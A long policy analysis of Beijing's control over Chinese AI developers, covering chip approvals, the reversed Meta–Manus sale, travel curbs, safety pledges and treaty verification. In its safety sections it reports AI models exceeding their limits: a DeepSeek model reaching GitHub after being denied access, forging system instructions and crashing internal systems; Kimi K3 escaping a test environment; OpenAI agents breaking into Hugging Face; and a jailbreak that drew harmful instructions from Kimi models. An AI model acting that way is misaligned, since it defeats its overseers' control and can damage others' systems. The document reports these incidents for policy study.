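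On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At January's price that would buy about 89,000 H200s, or 4 percent of the two million that companies had ordered. This comparison is rough because the sales figure isn't for the H200 alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia's halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Any fall in sales after the halt could be due to Nvidia's decision, so it isn't good evidence of Beijing's power.

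### Sharing out scarce chips

RAND found in June 2025 that China allocates AI chips inefficiently. Officials began approving H200 purchases after that, and those approvals could easily be inefficient too. Officials have to judge which laboratory would make the best use of each chip, and every laboratory has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. They are unlikely to have all needed the same number, so officials were probably sharing out a small quota.

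An approval is also worth a lot of money. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $112,000 per chip, compared with the official price of $27,000. Even if half the difference pays for the rest of the server and the dealer's work, permission to import 10,000 chips saves a company more than $400 million. The NDRC could use its approvals to win cooperation on other matters, although nobody has reported that it has done so.

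### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Developers could also use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models in Southeast Asian data centres that foreign companies owned and operated. The practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 that April, but it wasn't new. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

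American controls on physical exports didn't stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips from foreign owners. Exporters did need a licence to supply such chips to those companies' overseas units, according to guidance from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026). Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

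Beijing apparently didn't regard training on Nvidia chips outside the mainland, in Malaysia for example, as disobedience. Regulators told companies to use H200s in Hong Kong, and Beijing called Washington's move against rented computing "economic coercion". It seems to have wanted to reserve the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers while leaving Chinese developers free to train on Nvidia hardware elsewhere.

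The American rule of 16 November 2026 narrows that exit. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, or group of linked ones, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule's measure of computing power implies that each of these chips can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a company achieves 40 percent of that in practice, then

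training time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

The largest Chinese model released by October took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That training run would take more than two years on 750 chips and about two months on the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received, not counting experiments and failed runs.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. He would have had much less reason to complain if the company could easily have switched to Chinese chips.

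### What developers gave up

For about six months, leading developers got almost no H200s through official channels, then a small fraction of what they wanted. No major developer is known to have openly defied the instructions, although small quantities of chips came in through intermediaries. This is strong evidence that Beijing can block a purchase companies badly want, but weaker evidence that companies obey out of fear, because customs officers could stop the chips whatever managers decided.

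There is much less sign that Beijing got developers to train their best models on Chinese chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, separately claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwells for their latest models. If so, these companies broke or got round an American ban, but not necessarily a Chinese one. The claim about DeepSeek fits poorly with the account of its old Nvidia stockpile, because Blackwells came out only in late 2024 and Washington has never allowed their sale to China.

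Developers therefore lost a good deal of money and convenience, and probably some speed, but they kept using some Nvidia hardware. Moonshot and Alibaba still released their largest open models in July, just as officials were easing the ban. Nobody outside the companies knows how much better those models would have been if developers had been free to choose their chips.

The tight-control view predicted that developers would accept higher costs when Beijing insisted, and they did. It also predicted that they would move to Chinese chips, but the evidence that they have done so for training is weak. The July easing fits the view that control changes with conditions, because it came when computing power was short and applied to several companies at once. Developers also won exemptions by explaining their needs, as the divided-state view predicted, though no report identifies an agency that argued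 for them. Beijing may have had a different motive. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group suggested in January that it was holding out for bigger American concessions before Trump's visit.

### The missing figures

The NDRC's files would show how many chips each company requested, how many it got and what reasons officials gave. Company purchase records would be almost as useful if they separated Nvidia chips from Chinese ones, and chips used for training from those used for inference. Published accounts don't make these distinctions. Alibaba, for example, reported 50.5 billion yuan of capital spending for the third quarter of 2026, but that total could include almost any mix of chips.

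The best evidence about training would be logs that record the type, number and location of the chips used to train each flagship model. Outsiders can look for hardware patterns in published weights, but not in those of a closed model like Qwen4-Max, and the patterns don't show whether the chips were in Shanghai or Malaysia.

The loss of rented capacity in 2027 should make Beijing's choices easier to interpret. If officials release the H200s in Hong Kong, they will have put strong models ahead of sales for Chinese chipmakers. If they keep them out and ByteDance trains its next flagship model on Huawei chips, accepting a delay or lower performance, Beijing will have imposed a sacrifice that developers have so far largely avoided. That inference fails if Nvidia's halt also covers the chips in Hong Kong, because Beijing could then no longer release them.

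## Whether people, companies and capital can leave

ByteDance and Alibaba could train models in Southeast Asia while remaining Chinese companies. A developer might go further by moving its whole business abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Even a firm that stays can bargain with officials if they know it could leave, but without that option it has to rely on persuasion.

The most that officials can demand before a firm would do better to leave is roughly

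value at home − (value abroad − cost of moving)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory is worth $10 billion in China and $8 billion in Singapore, and that moving costs $1 billion. Officials can impose burdens worth up to $3 billion before the laboratory would be better off leaving. If it can't leave, they can impose up to $10 billion. To leave successfully, a laboratory needs founders and engineers, technology, and money, so officials may be able to stop it by blocking just one of these.

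### The sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents for tasks such as market research. It began in Wuhan and Beijing, and Chinese state media hailed it as the next DeepSeek after it launched its agent in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny. The move followed a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark.

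By the end of 2025 Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20 percent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation.

Chinese officials reacted within weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026) reports that MOFCOM announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also examined it. The company had left China, but two of the people it most depended on, co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were evidently back in the country. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the authorities barred them from leaving in March.

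On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the deal had closed in December or early in 2026, but Quartz (2026) reports that money had changed hands and Manus's staff had joined Meta before the order came.

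A person briefed on the thinking behind the order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus told the Financial Times that they expected it to work mainly as a warning against similar deals and as leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, because a completed deal is hard to undo, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The companies nevertheless carried out the order, although Meta had said that the deal complied fully with the law. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

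By 1 September Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, were running Manus again. Its future ownership was still unsettled, with Tencent under discussion as a possible largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Beijing had undone the sale, but Manus still had its headquarters in Singapore, and Meta's engineers kept what they had learned before the reversal.

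### The law behind the order

The NDRC acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. A foreign investor must notify officials before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that "control" can include a minority stake if it gives the investor material influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. They can also order the parties to reverse a completed deal, and O'Melveny describes Manus as the first they have unwound under these rules.

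The other available laws were less useful. According to O'Melveny, export controls and data rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. A competition case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation.

The NDRC gave no reasons, so it did not explain why selling a company with its headquarters in Singapore counted as foreign investment in China. Zhou thinks regulators gave more weight to the company's Chinese founders, technology and data than to its legal structure. The order's wording supports this view, since it refers to the Manus "project" and not to any particular company. This approach gives officials great freedom, but founders can't tell which ties they would have to cut before they could safely sell.

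MOFCOM can now catch such deals earlier because Announcement 48 also requires registration when a listed technology's "actual controller" becomes foreign. If a Beijing start-up sold listed technology to its Singapore parent, it would have to register the transfer. If an American company then bought the parent, that sale would also need registering because the technology's ultimate controller would change, even though the Singapore company would still be its legal owner.

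ChinaTalk says the revised catalogue effectively codifies the Manus case. Once it takes effect, a sale like that of Manus would need an export licence. Officials could refuse the licence before the buyer had paid, which is much simpler than separating two companies afterwards.

The duty covers only listed technologies, so it might not have applied to Manus itself. Part of Manus's value lay in coordinating several AI models, and a company that builds agents on other developers' models may own nothing that meets the proposed tests for advanced large models. Officials could still use the investment review, which doesn't depend on the catalogue.

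### Travel by permission

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had extended these restrictions to private AI companies. People doing advanced work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad, according to the report, which The Straits Times republished as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't necessarily need permission.

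Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank. The list included founders, researchers and executives, but its length and the full set of companies were unclear. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the two companies nor the industry ministry commented.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for a short holiday. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several people about the family rule. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese site, adds that the list would probably grow and that it was unclear whether every listed person's family faced the same rule.

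These reports describe an approval system, not a complete ban. Nobody has published the number of applications or refusals, so it is unclear whether listed engineers routinely get permission for conferences or have stopped asking. Neither report describes a company or an employee resisting. Open resistance would be risky, and anyone who wanted to resist quietly could take a job abroad before officials listed them.

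The approvals are separate from Order 841, though people often confuse the two. Order 841 is a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, that took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving China for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials needn't tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Some other bans in the regulation last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026).

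The immigration authority says the regulation won't affect normal travel. A police-university professor quoted in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) stresses that the person must have broken a rule and the conduct must also pose a possible danger. 宋 and 管, lawyers at Han Kun, agree in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the order creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country.

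The order is a poor legal basis for the approval lists, because an executive's husband who wants to holiday abroad hasn't broken an export rule. The lists look more like window guidance. Newtalk nevertheless presents the order as legal support for the later extension of the lists to families. The order fits the case of the Manus founders better, and the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (2026) says it now provides a clear basis for exit bans like the one in March.

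### American money

Capital can also leave when investors and employees sell their shares to someone abroad. On 24 April, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that regulators including the NDRC had told several private technology companies, among them the AI start-ups Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American investment unless they had explicit approval. ByteDance got a separate instruction not to allow sales of existing shares to American investors without clearance, according to a Reuters summary in The Indian Express, *China to curb US investment in tech companies*.

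The two instructions affect different people. Moonshot might lose new money for training models. ByteDance would get nothing from a sale of existing shares, so the instruction would mainly affect ByteDance's early investors and employees, who would lose potential buyers and probably have to accept a lower price.

The evidence for both instructions is second-hand. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and no published order has confirmed the account. The NDRC and the companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. In July, Huang and Li reported that officials were still in early discussions about tighter limits on foreign investment in AI companies. The April guidance was therefore probably an informal instruction to selected firms rather than a settled rule for the industry.

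Its effect is also hard to measure because Washington has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025. If Moonshot's next funding round has no American investors, either government could be responsible. It would be better evidence if Beijing refused a deal that Washington allowed and Moonshot wanted.

### What a closed exit gives the state

The Manus case is the strongest evidence of state power in the five tests. Manus's founders and Meta wanted the deal and had completed it, and the company had already moved its headquarters out of China. Beijing still got the deal reversed within eight months of its announcement. This contradicts the view that leading firms can defy officials whenever enough money is at stake.

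But the order only blocked one buyer, and Manus afterwards went back to building general-purpose agents for customers worldwide. Likewise, rules on travel or American money don't determine what a founder builds. None of these measures shows the state choosing research projects or deciding how a model is designed.

They could still affect those choices indirectly. Take the laboratory worth $10 billion at home, and suppose that after Manus its founder thinks a move abroad has a 50% chance of being reversed. If a reversal would leave the company worth $4 billion, leaving is now worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = $5 billion on average, so officials can demand up to $5 billion before leaving becomes the better choice. Previously they could demand $3 billion. One reversal therefore gives officials more bargaining power over companies that never tried to leave. They might use it to win concessions on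 chips or open releases, although there is no report of anyone trading a travel permit for either.

Under tight control, officials would reverse departures that mattered to them, and they did. Others would also give up trying to leave, which is harder to observe because sales that nobody attempts leave no record. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* does describe a chilling effect on founders.

On the divided-state view, firms should have the least room when they try to leave. Several agencies examined the Manus deal, and no ministry or city is known to have spoken up for the company. The view that control comes and goes can explain why officials acted in 2026, when they were worried about losing technology. It explains less well why they did not stop Manus from leaving in the summer of 2025, when DeepSeek had already made Chinese leaders confident about AI.

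### Why earlier departures went unpunished

Zhou calls offshore restructuring a common pattern among Chinese technology start-ups, which used it to raise foreign capital and escape some regulation while keeping access to Chinese engineers and customers. Moonshot had an offshore holding structure before its planned Hong Kong listing. Officials evidently tolerated much of this restructuring, so in Manus's case they were probably provoked by the sale to Meta rather than the relocation.

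The timing supports that reading, since MOFCOM announced its assessment about half a year after the move but only weeks after the sale. Officials may also have underrated Manus until they saw what Meta would pay for it. If they objected to American ownership, a start-up can still move to Singapore and stay independent. If they were merely slow to recognize the company's value, they will probably stop the next move before any buyer appears.

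New rules already make late departures harder. Order 837, a State Council regulation on investment abroad, prohibits companies from transferring restricted technology by sending technical staff overseas, according to a review on the legal directory Chambers. It also creates a security review for outbound investment, but officials have yet to publish the thresholds and procedures. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, expects reviewers to trace where a company developed its technology, regardless of where the company is based.

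Founders could respond by incorporating abroad from the start, but that may not be enough if they keep working in China. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, warns that even a founder's temporary presence there may bring a company under Order 837. The safest course would be to leave before developing anything valuable and to hire elsewhere. Founders would then give up access to China's engineers, who are one of the main reasons to build an AI company there.

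There is no reliable count of founders who have made this choice. If a Chinese graduate starts a company in California, it isn't counted as a firm that left China, and she might have gone there anyway. Travel controls could also discourage people from coming back. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that returning to China might now be a one-way journey. Someone who trained in America, as Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin did, would now have to weigh that risk before going home to start a company.

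### The evidence still missing

Travel records would be the best evidence of how tight the controls are. The useful details are how many people need approval, how often officials refuse it, and whether most refusals are for trips to the United States or for job moves. If refusals rose when a company resisted officials on an unrelated matter, that would suggest officials were using travel as a bargaining tool.

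What happens next to Manus could also be evidence of how much control Beijing exerts. If Xiao and Ji can travel freely and choose their own investors, Beijing will have done no more than block Meta. If officials pick the new owner or make the company return to China, they will have begun to direct its future. The ownership papers would help only with an account of who proposed the buyer, because Tencent, already an investor, could want a larger stake for its own reasons.

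The best test would be another prominent start-up moving its team and technology to Singapore without selling to an American company. If officials let it leave and it kept its Chinese customers, the option of leaving would still give some founders bargaining power. If officials stopped it at the registration stage, founders who wanted to leave would have to do so before they had anything officials wanted to keep.

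## What company safety promises and Beijing's signature are worth

Developers that can't easily leave China make their safety promises under Beijing's authority, so the value of those promises to people abroad who worry about dangerous AI depends partly on how much control the state has. Promises from mostly autonomous companies could be worth having if the companies keep them. A foreign government might get more from a treaty with Beijing if the state controls the companies, provided it can make them comply and prove that it has.

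### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they measure their models' risks and when they would hold a model back. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign, although the organisers had approached others. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

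In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud business and the state-owned China Mobile. (The English text calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name.) Moonshot isn't on this first list.

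The Chinese signatories promised to put a named leader in charge of safety and to have specialists attack each model before release to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and study the dangers of new systems such as AI agents. Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to define the risks they would not accept and what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese signatories agreed only to set "realistic safety risk baselines", and their text doesn't require a company to stop at any point. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over.

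The Chinese pledge puts its signatories under "the oversight of all stakeholders", but it names no auditor and sets no penalty. The alliance behind it, which the industry ministry guides, had also helped the CAC prepare its rules on deepfakes. A company could therefore have signed because it cared about safety, wanted to please the ministry, or expected the pledge to become law and wanted to help write that law. Moonshot did not sign, which suggests that signing was not compulsory, at least for a start-up.

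### What they have done since

Z.ai's Seoul promise is the easiest to check because it involved publishing a document. Two years later Z.ai still had no public safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

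| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Public safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

The three Chinese companies scored far below the American leaders. But Elon Musk's xAI scored lower than two of the Chinese companies, and the French company Mistral came last, so Chinese state control can't fully explain the low scores. A company's independence also doesn't guarantee that it will keep its promises. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

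The reviewers say the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own safety work. The institute's report describes leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". If that is fair, these companies are free to write their own safety rules and mostly haven't. The institute also warns its reviewers that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare, because Chinese companies often follow draft laws and optional standards before they have to, while American companies more often make voluntary commitments. The institute doesn't know which kind of promise companies are more likely to keep.

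The most detailed Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a safety research group. In mid-2025 they published a process for managing the risks of advanced models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign systems. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step, but says that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by then. It also reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic pledge that summer. That claim is doubtful, because the Future of Life Institute says DeepSeek signed the version updated in July 2025.

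Published test results are as scarce as frameworks. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The percentage is a rough measure because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, the companies may have tested in private, and SemiAnalysis offered no equivalent figure for American developers. More telling, no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

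Some companies do volunteer awkward facts. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* compares the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026. DeepSeek disclosed that one of its models, during training or testing, had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access by other routes, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. No known rule required DeepSeek to publish this. The company can therefore be fairly candid about individual failures and still score badly on an index that also rewards formal policies.

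### Removing hacking skills before release

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models were also weaker at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had proposed an export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks.

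The December 2024 pledge probably had little to do with Tencent and Moonshot weakening their models. Tencent had signed it but Moonshot apparently hadn't, and the pledge doesn't mention offensive hacking.

The draft ban gave both companies a strong commercial reason to act. A model that could carry out serious attacks might become illegal to export, and Moonshot in particular was discussing revenue sharing with American cloud companies. Few paying customers need that capability, so the companies would lose little by removing it if doing so kept foreign markets open.

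The companies also had reasons of their own. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. In October the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Moonshot had also begun a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Embarrassments like these might lead any company to act without prompting from officials.

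Knowing Tencent's method would help establish whether it acted before or after the draft appeared. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that developers can remove material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. If Tencent did this, it probably decided to before the draft appeared, because training a large model takes weeks and preparing the data takes longer. If it taught a finished model to refuse certain requests, it could have decided after 16 October. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, well before the draft, but it had attended MOFCOM's private meetings that summer.

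Companies with different owners made similar changes within a short period, which suggests that something outside each company prompted them. The draft rule and worldwide alarm about AI-assisted hacking probably both contributed. No one has reported an order from the state, so the companies seem to have complied with the draft before they had to, and they may have thought the rule sensible.

Models that these companies offer only inside China could help distinguish the two motives. An export ban gives a developer no reason to weaken a model that never leaves the country, so if those models have the same limits, that would point towards genuine concern or a domestic rule. If MOFCOM dropped the ban from its final catalogue and the companies kept the limits, that would also suggest the ban was not their only reason.

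The effect of these changes on safety is uncertain. Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after them. Li calls removing training material a good but imperfect compromise, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further.

### Beijing's own standards

In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. One of its officials said China intended to embed security measures while models are still under development. That could be a real change, since it would cover research that the 2023 rules exempt. But Ding and Anderson's account of the statement includes no text, deadline or penalty.

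Other agencies had already taken similar steps. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy telling developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July the authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models.

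The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by the national standards committee TC260 under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI is starting to improve itself and might develop beyond human control. But it makes promoting innovation the first priority and, as SemiAnalysis points out, creates no binding duties for models above a given level of capability. Officials have therefore acknowledged the danger in writing but have not yet required a laboratory to stop at any particular point.

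### The September dialogue

The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Talks between the governments have developed slowly. In August 2024 Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was already discussing another round in Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

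A dialogue and an incident channel don't limit what anyone may train or release, but the channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent attacked a foreign power grid, for example, officials might need to establish quickly that no government had ordered the attack. Beijing should have information to share, because Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but whether to share it is a political choice.

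### Signing, enforcing and proving

A treaty limiting AI development would require much more of Beijing, which would have to be willing to sign, able to make Chinese developers comply, and able to convince Washington that they had.

Beijing's willingness to sign an agreement depends on the text and on who convenes the talks. In November 2023 it joined the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Wang notes that in 2024 it didn't sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and rejected a declaration on military AI, and that it rejected another military AI declaration in early 2026. The United States also stayed out of the 2026 declaration. Wang sees a consistent preference for cooperation between states that respects sovereignty and leaves little room for outside groups. A bilateral deal about dangerous models would suit that preference better than a convention on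 rights. China's state security minister has warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threaten Chinese infrastructure, so Beijing has something to gain from limits that bind both sides.

Beijing could enforce prohibitions most easily at home. It kept most H200 chips out of the mainland and reversed the sale of Manus, so it could probably stop a known company from releasing a particular model. A duty to make models safe would be harder to enforce, because officials would have to judge technical work that few of them understand.

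Limits on training fall in between. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments ban training above a set amount of computation and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but smuggled chips often leave no formal records. If Chinese developers have trained on banned Blackwell chips, as some outsiders claim, Beijing may not know where all the country's best chips are. A city government that wants to keep a famous laboratory might also be reluctant to help find them.

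Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treats proving compliance as a separate problem from enforcing it. A government could honestly count and monitor all its chips and still fail to convince a rival, which would also want to know about military sites and secret state research. Deleting a dangerous model is even harder to prove, because anyone with access to its weights can copy them. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. Beijing's power over DeepSeek or Alibaba would do little to convince Washington, because the sites it most wanted to see might belong to the Chinese army.

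### The 2015 hacking agreement

Beijing has made a comparable promise before. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. It resembled a limit on AI in that Beijing promised to give up something secret and valuable to Chinese industry.

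The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. In June 2016 it reported that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding. Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan in the months after the agreement.

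The restraint didn't last. In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior official at America's National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security.

These figures are more consistent with control that varies over time than with a state that can't control its hackers. Break-ins fell sharply while Xi was reorganising the army and wanted to avoid sanctions, and American complaints returned after relations worsened. But we can't tell from the timing alone whether Xi permitted the later hacking or agencies resumed it on their own.

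The precedent is also encouraging because foreign companies could estimate China's compliance without Beijing's help, using the traces hackers leave on their victims' networks. That may not carry over to AI, because training a forbidden model inside China would leave no such traces abroad. Outsiders might notice the electricity use or see the model once someone released it, but by then the limit would already have failed. An AI treaty would also have to bind private laboratories, whereas the 2015 promise covered only what the state itself did or supported.

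### How control weakens trust

The power that would let Beijing stop a model's release would also let it stop an announcement about an accident. Colville gives a small example. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Colville argues that in China both the developer and the victim are less reliable sources, because the rules require reports to the authorities but not to the public.

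Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident could become known through the developer, the victim or an employee, and that each independently has a 40 percent chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 78 percent

If one authority decides for all of them, and is 40 percent likely to allow publication, the chance that an accident is made public is only 40 percent. A foreign official who thought an accident was 20 percent likely, and then heard nothing, should lower that estimate to about 5 percent if the companies decide separately, but only to 13 percent if one authority decides for them.

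State control can also keep a government better informed. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure of AI incidents, and American laboratories largely regulate themselves. If Chinese companies obey the reporting rules, Beijing may learn about some accidents sooner than Washington would about similar ones at home. An incident channel would make that knowledge useful to others only if officials could share it without feeling that they had lost face.

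### Whom to negotiate with

A foreign negotiator's choice of counterpart depends on which account of Chinese control is right.

| View | Main counterpart | Worth of a company's promise | Main danger in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is tight | The top party leadership | Low, unless officials back it | Beijing hides violations that it has ordered or allowed |
| The state is divided | The ministries that would enforce each clause, and the developers | Considerable on technical practice | Agencies and cities delay or reinterpret the terms |
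| Control comes and goes | The leadership, while it is worried about AI | Good only while official priorities last | Enforcement fades when those priorities change |

If the party-state controls its AI developers tightly, a negotiator who gets Xi's agreement has most of what China can offer on enforcement and should spend the remaining effort on inspection. Meetings with DeepSeek or Alibaba would mainly be a way to learn about the technology. A company's safety statement would deserve little weight on any subject officials consider sensitive, because outsiders couldn't tell whether its managers were free to say something else.

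If the state is divided, Xi's signature only starts another round of bargaining. MOFCOM would have to write limits on releases into its export rules, the CAC would cover services open to the public, and the NDRC would probably have a say over chips. If a negotiator ignored one of these agencies, its part of the treaty might never take effect. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 to represent the country in international discussions, is an easier place to start, but it can't give orders to a ministry or a company. According to AI Frontiers, it had no staff or budget of its own in its first year.

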